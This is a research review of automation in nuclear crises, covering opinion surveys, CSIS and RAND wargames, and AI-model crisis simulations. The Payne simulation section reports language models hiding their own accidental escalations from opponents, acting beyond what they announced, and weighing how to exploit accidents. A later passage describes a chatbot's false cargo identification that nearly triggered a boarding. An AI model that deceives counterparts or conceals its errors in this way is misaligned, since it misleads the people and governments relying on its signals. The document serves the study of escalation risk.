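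In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a commentary for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect that it would be extremely difficult to verify that a state had automated its launch decisions, because no state would want to share source code in which an enemy might find a weakness. They add that if automation helps with coercion, a state has an incentive to pretend that it has automated. But they think a rival might believe the claim if the state were losing a war or had an autocratic ruler who distrusted his own military. A leader who announced the system publicly would also put his reputation at stake.

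The commentary suggests that a reasonable non-zero probability of automation might be enough to make states consider backing down. The survey results do not support this, because participants never had to decide whether to believe an uncertain claim. People might react strongly to a 10 per cent chance that the system is on, or they might dismiss it as a bluff. Researchers could test this with a simple extension in which each group is told a different level of confidence from intelligence agencies that the system is on. They could then see whether the effect fades gradually as confidence falls or disappears below some level.

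Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". Most MPs and members of the public did not change their position when the threat became automated.

### What people already believe about machines

People who know that a system is on and what triggers it still have to guess how reliable it is. Many Americans assume that an autonomous weapon makes more mistakes than a person. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (*Algorithmic Aversion?*, 2024) surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022 about an imaginary UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a drone flown by a remote pilot or one whose program chose the target. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

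When the text gave no figures for this risk, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. Among people told that both drones carried the same risk, the odds of choosing the autonomous one were twice as high, which implies a share of about 13 per cent. Telling people that the remote-controlled drone carried a modestly higher risk multiplied the odds by another ten, which implies a share of roughly 60 per cent. A bigger advantage for the autonomous drone made no significant further difference. The doubling is less certain than the tenfold increase, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded people who had misremembered the stated risk.

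In a separate survey, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 Americans for their own estimates of the chance of misidentifying a target. The average was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. The researchers had based the figures in their main experiment partly on records of past American drone strikes, in which about one in eight of the people killed was a civilian. The 37 per cent estimate looks high beside that share, but the share of civilians among the dead is a different measure from the chance of misidentifying a target, so the comparison cannot show that people overestimated the risk.

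These answers help explain why the British public expected more accidents from an automated nuclear system. They also suggest that this expectation is easy to change, at least in a survey. One sentence about relative risk changed the result from a large majority against the autonomous drone to a majority for it. But in a crisis, a rival would have less reason to trust an operator's figures than survey participants have to trust a researcher's.

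People who thought the two drones were equally risky still tended to choose the remote-controlled one, so expected mistakes do not fully explain the dislike of automated drones. In a third survey, of 1,037 Americans, 41 per cent said it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so. Someone threatened by an automated weapon may therefore react partly with moral disgust, which a question about the chance of nuclear use would not measure.

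The Americans in these surveys were judging a weapon that their own side might use on insurgents, so they had no reason to fear it, and nobody was trying to coerce them. A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China makes this gap somewhat less worrying. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting errors affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three. But the experiment did not test how people judge an enemy's autonomous weapon, because the enemy was the weapon's target.

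### What experts expect

Specialists also tend to think that new technology makes nuclear crises more dangerous. For *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt (2021) surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They concluded that emerging technologies destabilise deterrence by raising nuclear risk, but may also create opportunities for disarmament. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the survey showed that a large majority expected technologies such as AI to increase the risk of inadvertent escalation.

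The project covered AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre in flight. VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, a summary of Onderco and Zutt's October 2020 webinar, reports that the vast majority of experts considered all three destabilising and ranked hypersonic weapons the most disruptive. The speakers also said the technologies could make it harder for states to signal to each other in a crisis. The summary mentions 427 experts, far more than the 85 in the published article, so the published number is safer to use.

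Onderco and Zutt's survey is weaker evidence about automated threats than the British experiments. It did not compare an automated threat with a human-controlled one, so it cannot show how much difference automation makes. The experts judged whole classes of technology, and AI has changed a great deal since 2020. According to Jaeck, who later worked on the same subject, they also came mainly from Western countries, but in a Baltic crisis the views of Russian planners would matter at least as much.

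The article's subtitle refers to the wisdom of the crowd, the tendency of many independent guesses to average out close to the truth. Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. Experts who read the same papers and remember the same false alarms are likely to make some of the same errors, and asking more experts would not remove those errors.

### Why nobody can mark the answers

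Surveys can show whether automation changes people's beliefs, but not whether it makes those beliefs more accurate. We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting how often it rained on days when she gave a 40 per cent chance of rain. There is no such record for automated nuclear threats. Even if Russia invaded Estonia and made exactly this threat, one outcome would reveal little about whether 39 per cent was a good estimate.

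In both public studies, a majority thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line after an explicit threat, while the MPs' average estimate was about 39 per cent. Either that majority or the average MP must be off by more than five percentage points, but the answers don't show which is closer to the truth. MPs may understand deterrence better, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, but most of them are not nuclear experts, and greater familiarity with politics may just have made them more confident that leaders keep control.

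It is just as hard to tell whether the MPs are right about accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith than the public in the tests a state would run before switching on such a system. Russia's tests could rule out common faults but not reproduce a nuclear crisis. For the same reason, the public's extra 13 points may be too high or too low.

Researchers could test how accurately people judge risk by simulating an air-defence battery whose error rate they had set. They could show people the battery's record, ask them to estimate the chance of a wrongful shot, and compare the estimates with the true rate. They could then hide some of the corrected errors, or change the battery's settings without warning, and see how far the estimates drifted from the true rate. This would test how well people learn from the kind of evidence a rival might have, although their mistakes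 about a simple battery might not carry over to a nuclear system.

Survey participants also choose alone, within minutes and without facing any consequences. A government in the Estonia scenario would have military advisers, allies with their own demands and an opponent who reacted to each move. It could look for more intelligence, send a private message to Moscow or help Estonia without using missiles or aircraft. People might be more willing to cross the line after a week of failed negotiations than they were in a questionnaire, or less willing once the first aircraft were ready to take off.

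## What happens in simulated crises when the other side is hard to read?

In wargames run by a Washington think tank in 2023, players who did not know how a rival used AI tried harder to talk to the rival, but also struck it harder once the fighting had spread. In a 2026 study, AI models played both sides of a nuclear crisis and treated each other's accidents as deliberate escalation. There were only a few games, and their rules often favoured escalation, so they are better evidence of which mistakes are possible than of how common those mistakes would be.

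In a wargame, players run a state during an invented crisis, and researchers record their decisions as it unfolds. Unlike survey participants, players can argue with each other and make new decisions after the other side moves.

### Experts facing an unknown machine

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran the 2023 games with 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, they played Green, a nuclear-armed state with a treaty ally, Orange. Another nuclear power, Purple, had a maritime dispute with Orange.

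CSIS randomly split the players into two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but different intelligence about Purple's AI. The informed group knew how extensive Purple's AI capabilities were. The uninformed group knew that Purple had AI, but not how Purple used it to make decisions. In the running example, the uninformed players would know that the air-defence battery exists, but not whether it is in automatic mode, what triggers it or how often it makes mistakes.

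CSIS had scripted Purple's moves, so Purple escalated in every round whatever the players did. The game opened with a crisis between Purple and Orange. In round two, Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers. In round three, it struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and warned that it might use nuclear weapons if Green attacked again.

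| What CSIS compared | Informed players | Uninformed players | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, mix of diplomatic, economic, informational and military moves | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| Round 1, strength of moves on a scale of 1 to 6 | 10 at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 at level 1, 23 at level 3 | No |
| Rounds 2 and 3, part of Purple's military network to attack | Leaned towards decision-making systems | Leaned towards weapons | No |
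| Rounds 2 and 3, nuclear risk of their own response | Similar | Similar | No |
| Round 3, military response | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack | Yes |

In round one, each player chose three of 24 possible moves. The informed players spent more time discussing Purple's leaders than its machines. Worries about what Purple's AI could and couldn't do strongly influenced the uninformed group's decisions. Both groups wanted more surveillance.

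The uninformed players put more effort into diplomacy. They favoured direct contact and mediation by a third country, and wanted to move ships and aircraft away from Purple. They also wanted to find out whether Purple's AI might misread Green's intentions. Some worried that extra surveillance could push Purple into deploying forces, but the players decided the information was worth the risk.

The uninformed players also seem to have probed Purple more firmly. They made 23 moves at level 3, meant to test Purple's capabilities and resolve, while the informed players made 14. Informed players used more of the mildest moves because they expected Purple's AI to detect weak signals. The gap at level 3 could be due to chance. CSIS's percentages imply about 39 moves in each group, which would give a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, if every move were an independent choice.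 But each player made three of the choices, and with six levels to compare, one could easily stand out by chance.

CSIS doubts that Purple's AI would mistake extra surveillance for preparations for war. Wars are rare, so a system that learned from past deployments should treat war as an unlikely explanation. That is reassuring only if Purple's leaders are willing to ignore unlikely explanations. A government afraid of losing its missiles on the ground might have set the alarm to go off at a 1 per cent chance of attack, in which case an estimate of 2 per cent would trigger it.

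Informed players preferred to target Purple's decision-making systems, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Uninformed players preferred to target weapons, because destroying them would help regardless of how Purple made its decisions. Some also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make its advice worse.

That worry would be more serious with a system like Perimeter, because losing contact with the high command was reportedly one of the conditions for giving the bunker crew launch authority. An attacker who doesn't know what triggers the other side's automation could therefore set it off while trying to slow it down.

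Informed and uninformed players differed significantly only in round three. Informed players chose limited strikes, hoping to leave Purple a way out. Uninformed players chose a stronger conventional attack, arguing that hitting hard would keep the war from growing. Yet both groups rated the nuclear risk of their own responses similarly. If the stronger attack was more dangerous, the uninformed players did not account for that.

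The rating scale makes this hard to confirm. It ran from "no risk" through various kinds of retaliation to a large nuclear attack on civilians, and did not include probabilities. A player who saw a 1 per cent chance of a limited nuclear attack could pick the same number as one who saw a 40 per cent chance.

### What 29 players can show

The CSIS games had so few players that they could rule out only very large effects. With about 14 players in each group, if 30 per cent of one group chose an option, roughly 80 per cent of the other would have to choose it for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The games could easily have missed an effect the size of the one in the first British survey, where automation raised the public's estimate of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points.

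The small sample is also a reason to doubt the one positive result, as is the number of comparisons. CSIS made at least six between the groups. Six independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result even if the information about AI made no difference. The players' answers also weren't independent, because people in the same room discussed their options and one persuasive player could have swayed several others.

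CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's AI make escalation more likely once fighting has begun, though still below the nuclear level. The round-three result fits that conclusion but is too weak to establish it. Players also couldn't learn whether their choices were wise, because the script had Purple escalate even if they did nothing. Restraint could therefore never prevent escalation, and nobody could find out whether a stronger attack would have frightened Purple or provoked it.

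CSIS also argues that its results count against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But every player faced a Purple with AI, and testing that view would require another group facing a Purple without it. CSIS suggests a comparison of this kind for future research, along with including more players from outside the United States.

### Autonomy settings as signals

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes an earlier wargame in which players put their systems on different autonomy settings to show resolve and commitment during a conflict.

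Schelling argued that a side can signal resolve by raising the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. In a simulated crisis, a player can do this by giving machines more freedom to fire. RAND's key findings show that players tried to send this signal, but not that their opponents understood it.

RAND also reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game. The battery on the disputed coast could also cause unintended escalation if it shot down a surveillance drone before the battery's commanders had time to consider what the loss would mean to the rival. If the rival's systems also return fire within seconds, there could be several exchanges before either government meets.

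According to RAND, crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This is possibly because sinking a crewed ship kills people and makes retaliation more likely, while a government can accept the loss of a drone. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, a rival's machines might react quickly to a threat but fail to recognize when the other side then backs down.

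RAND calls its report exploratory. Its game makes a chain of events like the one at the battery more plausible, but a single game is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

### A simulation with built-in accidents

The CSIS games did not test whether players could recognise an accident. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built accidents into a study published in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

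On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options. Payne also gave each option a number that the models could not see, such as 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

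Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the simulation could replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The simulation told the affected model that its escalation was an accident, but showed its opponent only the action.

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation prompted the affected models to consider revealing the accidents, but no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias".

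It was often reasonable to assume that an opponent meant to escalate, although Payne describes this assumption as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. When Claude took actions above 200 on Payne's scale, it went beyond its announced intention 60 to 70 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent accident rate, only about 15 per cent of those cases would be accidents, so an opponent that assumed Claude acted deliberately would usually be right.

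The same assumption would usually be wrong about a more honest opponent. If a state deliberately exceeded its announcements only 5 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent accident rate would make about 69 per cent of its overshoots accidental. A rival therefore needs to know both how often the state's systems fail and how often it deliberately exceeds its announcements to judge whether a single overshoot was an accident.

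The simulation also encouraged the models to assume bad faith. It showed each model a list of its opponent's recent announcements and actions. Nuclear-level actions that went far beyond the announcement stayed in a separate record of "significant past deceptions", sometimes for more than ten turns. A large accident would have gone into that record too. Payne's results therefore show that the models failed to question the "deceptions" label, but not that they would have assumed bad faith without it.

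Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, which could be useful. Claude, by contrast, reasoned that an accident might have exposed its reluctance to escalate on purpose. A government whose battery fired by mistake could reason either way, and in both cases it might prefer not to disclose the error.

In Schelling's theory, a rival backs down because it fears losing control of the crisis. Payne's models faced a real chance of losing control each time they made a nuclear-level move, but the opposing model de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 such moves. For moves at 450 or above, the paper's text gives 18 per cent, while a table in its appendix gives 14 per cent (4 of 28). These figures don't separate accidents from deliberate moves, so they can't show whether the models would have been more cautious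 if they had recognised the accidents.

The models predicted each other's moves fairly well most of the time. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. Forecasts were more likely to be badly wrong as a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline.

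In one simulated crisis, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's reasoning resembled that of the rival that watches the battery for a quiet month and decides it is safe. Most of Gemini's evidence came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover, so it was a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do when time was running out.

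### What the 95 and 86 per cent measure

Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) involved tactical nuclear use, which he defines as any action at 450 or above. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne also found that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games.

Press reports confused some of the figures. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives 95 per cent as the share of games with nuclear strikes and also as the share with signalling, without explaining that these are separate results. It says that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 79 per cent of its games, but that was Gemini's figure, and GPT-5.2's was 64 per cent. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, writes that the models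 went further than their own reasoning supported in 86 per cent of games, but that figure is the share of games in which the simulation caused at least one accident.

Even the correct 95 per cent may overstate how often the models deliberately used nuclear weapons. It counts everything at 450 or above as use, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats to attack cities. The results also include actions that accidents made more extreme. Gemini deliberately chose one of the three moves that reached all-out nuclear war, but the other two happened because accidents escalated less extreme options that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

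### When models found a way out

Payne's rules gave the models good reason to escalate. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the instructions added pressure by stating that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

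In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found more restraint when they used different rules. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations.

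League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Because their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the way players made moves, they could not tell which difference explained the greater restraint. Their results suggest that goals matter, since the players could improvise in all three versions but used nuclear weapons only after Red received its instruction. A larger experiment could find that a fixed menu of moves also makes escalation more likely.

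Other explanations focus on the models' training. Payne thinks that training on human ratings of its answers may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that the text used to train language models contains plenty of deterrence theory and coercive strategy but comparatively little reasoning about de-escalation. They also consider Payne's study more careful than most of the headlines about it.

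League and Dawson propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the type of moves separately. The results would help show how well a rival could judge a state that relies on AI advice. If escalation comes mainly from training, the rival could learn much by testing the same model. If it comes mainly from the goal, the rival would also need to know the operator's instructions, which the operator could keep secret and change with a single sentence.

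### Models and people compared

Earlier studies disagree about whether models are more aggressive than people. In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive.

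By contrast, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that in a December 2023 game about Taiwan, the human team was more aggressive, while the AI's advice was more reactive and defensive. Newer models have replaced the ones used in all these studies, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems would do.

A model's advice can also depend on which country it is advising. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds tested eight language models in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* and found that all of them recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. If a Western government asked such a model what Russia was likely to do, the same tendency might make its forecast too mild. But the study tested recommendations rather than forecasts, so the tendency may not carry over.

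In a real crisis, people would probably decide whether to follow the model's advice. In tests by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, West Point cadets often rejected correct advice when identifying aircraft. Judging whether another government intends to open fire is harder, because even a clear image can't settle the question and the model may be just as uncertain.

### From games to real governments

A game may make its players look more aggressive than a real government would be. League and Dawson point out that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. Players come to make decisions and may find waiting unsatisfying, while a head of government may be relieved to wait another day. The CSIS script and Payne's scoring rules added to this bias because both gave players little to gain from holding back.

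Researchers are also testing whether AI could play the enemy in games for human players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise about a conflict between NATO allies and Russia in the Arctic. The exercise tested whether an AI opponent could pursue coherent goals and behave in ways experts would find realistic. An opponent that passes this test may be useful for training, but experts who underestimate Russia could judge an AI opponent realistic even if it reflects the same mistake.

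A small change to Payne's simulation would test more directly how well players judge accidents. After each escalation, Payne could prompt the opposing model to estimate how likely it was that the action was unintended, then compare the estimates with the program's record of real accidents. If he also varied the accident rate between games, he could see whether the models' estimates changed with it.

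Running the same test with people would require a large sample. Suppose a hotline raised the share of accidents that players recognised from 30 to 50 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 93 independent players in each group, more than six times as many people in total as CSIS had.

AI players could complete that many games far more cheaply, but repeating a game with one model shows only how that model behaves. The model may not be responding to its opponent. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson describe, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier.

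## Does misjudged risk lead to overconfidence or to panic?

Misjudged risk can lead to overconfidence or to panic. A rival that underestimates the danger of crossing a line is likely to press on, while one that overestimates the danger of leaving an automated system alone has a reason to attack it. In the best-known nuclear scares, frightened governments held back, though the outcome of a nuclear crisis has so far never depended on a machine-learning system.

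### How two governments can both be wrong

The operator's estimate of the risk affects how it sets the air-defence battery, and the rival's estimate determines whether it sends its patrol. Either estimate can be too low or too high.

| | Rival's estimate too low | Rival's estimate too high |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's estimate too low** | Both press on: the battery stays in automatic mode and the patrol flies | The rival concedes, or attacks a battery that its operator thinks harmless |
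| **Operator's estimate too high** | The operator restrains the battery, or relies on a fear that the rival doesn't feel, and the patrol flies | Both hold back, unless the rival thinks it is in danger even if it complies |

When the operator and its rival both underestimate the risk, neither takes precautions. The operator trusts its crew to catch mistakes, the rival trusts the operator, and a wrongful shot surprises them both.

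A rival concedes if it overestimates the conditional risk, but may attack if it overestimates the background risk. An operator that thinks its battery is harmless would struggle to see such an attack as self-defence and might take it for the start of a war.

Mistakes about risk also lead to mistakes about resolve. In the running example, the prize is worth 10 to the rival and disaster means a loss of 990. Suppose the rival thinks a patrol carries a 0.5 per cent risk and flies it, but the operator thinks the risk is 5 per cent. The operator may infer that the rival accepted a 5 per cent risk, which would make sense only if the prize were worth at least 52 to the rival. The operator may then give way to a rival that cares much less about the prize than the operator believes. If the estimates are reversed, the rival stays at home and the operator infers that the prize is worth less than 5 to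 the rival. The operator may then demand more next time and meet unexpected resistance.

### Why governments may underrate the danger

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects people's confidence in a new military technology to pass through three stages. During the automation bias period, hype makes people think the technology works better than it does, so they stop looking for its mistakes. Disappointment and accidents then create a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. In the third stage, calibration, experience brings people's beliefs into line with the technology's real performance.

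Horowitz thinks the automation bias period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A military might trust algorithms too much for early warning, or take chances in a crisis because it thinks AI surveillance has given it an advantage. During the trust gap, officers might ignore a good system that correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz compares this to the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better designs had matured. But he accepts that a little too much doubt could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. He calls the curve notional and says there isn't yet enough evidence to test how AI affects nuclear stability.

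An incident from spring 2026 fits the automation bias period, if press accounts are right. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* relays a CNN story that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying nuclear weapons materials. Aircraft were already in the air when officials realised that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and it based its conclusion on a combination of public information and secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report. CNN relied on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has issued a statement.

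In this case, officials feared the ship more than they should have because they trusted the chatbot too much. Overconfidence in a tool can cause panic about a rival when the tool raises a false alarm.

Horowitz's account is about users, who can learn from seeing a system fail. A rival sees few of the failures, and a software update can make what it learns from them out of date, so it may never learn to judge the system's reliability accurately. Horowitz recommends training people to understand what their algorithms can and can't do, but a rival can't easily train its staff on a system it has never handled.

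Hype can also make a rival overconfident and fearful at the same time. A rival that thinks highly of the operator's AI will expect the battery to make few mistakes, and so feel safer flying past it. It will also expect the AI to be good at finding its missile submarines, and so be more afraid of a surprise attack. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, writes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections. If he is right, Beijing may worry too little about American accidents and too much about a deliberate attack.

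Overconfidence can also come from a general belief about nuclear weapons. Under what strategists call the red-line model, each side's fear of nuclear war limits escalation, so smaller clashes are fairly safe. A leader who believes this will think a patrol past the battery is safe however often the battery makes mistakes. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, argues that this limit is an illusion, because a small clash can get out of control without anyone choosing nuclear war. He illustrates this with fictional scenarios of a war over Taiwan, which he says are not predictions. They can't show how often such a war would go nuclear.

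### The submarine B-59

In October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American commanders didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October, US Navy ships cornered one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the crew apparently never received it.

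The submarine B-59 was dangerously hot, its batteries were running out, and it had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and other officers calmed Savitsky down, and B-59 surfaced. Other veterans of the mission dispute parts of this story, so it is unclear how close Savitsky came to firing.

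The Americans underestimated the conditional risk and pressed on. They deliberately used practice charges too weak to sink a submarine, but they didn't know about the nuclear torpedo, so it could not deter them. B-59 then surfaced as they had planned, so they learned nothing from the outcome. The story of the torpedo reached a wide American audience only around 2002, when veterans of the crisis met in Havana. A similar encounter with an automated weapon could also end quietly and leave the rival more confident than before.

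### Why fear could lead to a first strike

The case for panic rests largely on Johnson's argument about inadvertent escalation. He starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look like preparations for an attack. AI makes this worse, because software that helps conventional weapons find and hit targets could also help them destroy nuclear launchers. China also keeps nuclear and conventional missile forces together, so an American strike on conventional missiles could look like an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

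AI may also leave leaders less time to work out what is happening. Chinese analysts worry that American AI could overwhelm their air defences and give commanders less warning of an attack. Leaders would also face more information, some of it false. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons within minutes may feel that it has to use them first. Johnson writes that this depends less on whether the American weapons would work than on whether the other side thinks they would.

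Dependence on digital networks also tempts both sides to strike early. If one side can't fight well without its networks, its enemy has a reason to attack them early, and the dependent side has a reason to strike before that happens.

In January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected the United States to retaliate. Hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators said that the crew had failed to realign its radar after moving the battery, couldn't reach its commanders, and fired without approval. No one has shown that the battery used a learned system, but the case supports the view that a battery is more dangerous when its crew expects an attack. It doesn't show that governments panic, because neither Washington nor Tehran escalated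 in response.

A government would need to be much more fearful of an attack to start a nuclear war than to strike a single system. Suppose launching first would mean a loss of 800, because the enemy would retaliate, while waiting and then suffering a surprise attack would mean a loss of 1,000. Launching first makes sense only if the government thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. Attacking the battery in the running example made sense at a background risk of only about 5 per cent. If governments panic, they are therefore more likely to begin by attacking a radar or a command network, though the other side might still mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

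The 80 per cent threshold depends on how much retaliation a government expects. If it thought AI surveillance would let it destroy most of the enemy's missiles in a first strike, it might expect to lose only 400 by launching first. It would then launch if it thought an enemy attack was more than 40 per cent likely. Horowitz accordingly puts great weight on whether a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident states are that they can, the less likely he thinks they are to use AI in dangerous ways. He also doubts that AI will soon make a disarming strike reliable, because an attacker would have to track many mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved.

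### Did Able Archer frighten Moscow?

The usual historical example of panic is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations were already very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. The KGB was also running Operation RYaN, a programme to detect signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

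Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, said that Moscow sent its foreign stations a false report of an alert at American bases. American intelligence also saw signs that Soviet forces had put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. In a 1990 report declassified in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

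Other evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were less afraid. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who studied Warsaw Pact records, argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth, because the Soviet side followed the exercise closely and understood what it was. Gordievsky himself said that KGB officers abroad sent alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. A rival's intelligence service can therefore make a danger look greater than its officers think it is.

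The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, which it fixed at 100. According to the advisory board, the KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Expressing Moscow's fear as an exact number did not make it any more accurate.

Even if Soviet leaders were badly frightened, they did not attack. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general responsible for intelligence in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity but recommended against raising the American alert level. The advisory board thought he had made the right choice by instinct, since he had little guidance about how worried Moscow might be. If an automated system had raised the American alert to match the Soviet one, Perroots might not have had that choice.

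### Should a state sabotage AI that it fears?

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that depends on states judging each other's AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the AI company Scale. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect to be sabotaged, none would try to dominate the others in this way.

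Under the proposal, a state has to judge how close its rival is to building dangerous AI. Sabotage may no longer work if the state waits too long, but acting too early may start a conflict over a harmless project. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is dangerous, and that a state's intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of the dangerous projects but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a state that sabotaged all of them would mostly hit harmless ones. It might still prefer this to missing a dangerous one, especially if covert sabotage had few drawbacks.

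Lonergan doubts that such a threat would be clear enough to deter. A state can't easily tell a rival what not to build when nobody can describe it or list reliable signs that it is near. She also objects that the proposal assumes it will be obvious when a state crosses the threshold, and that the state will then be able to put its AI to effective military use. If states expect an enormous advantage from superintelligence, threats may not stop them. She accepts that threats to data centres, power supplies or access to chips could have some influence, but thinks states are more likely to succeed in deterring particular uses of AI.

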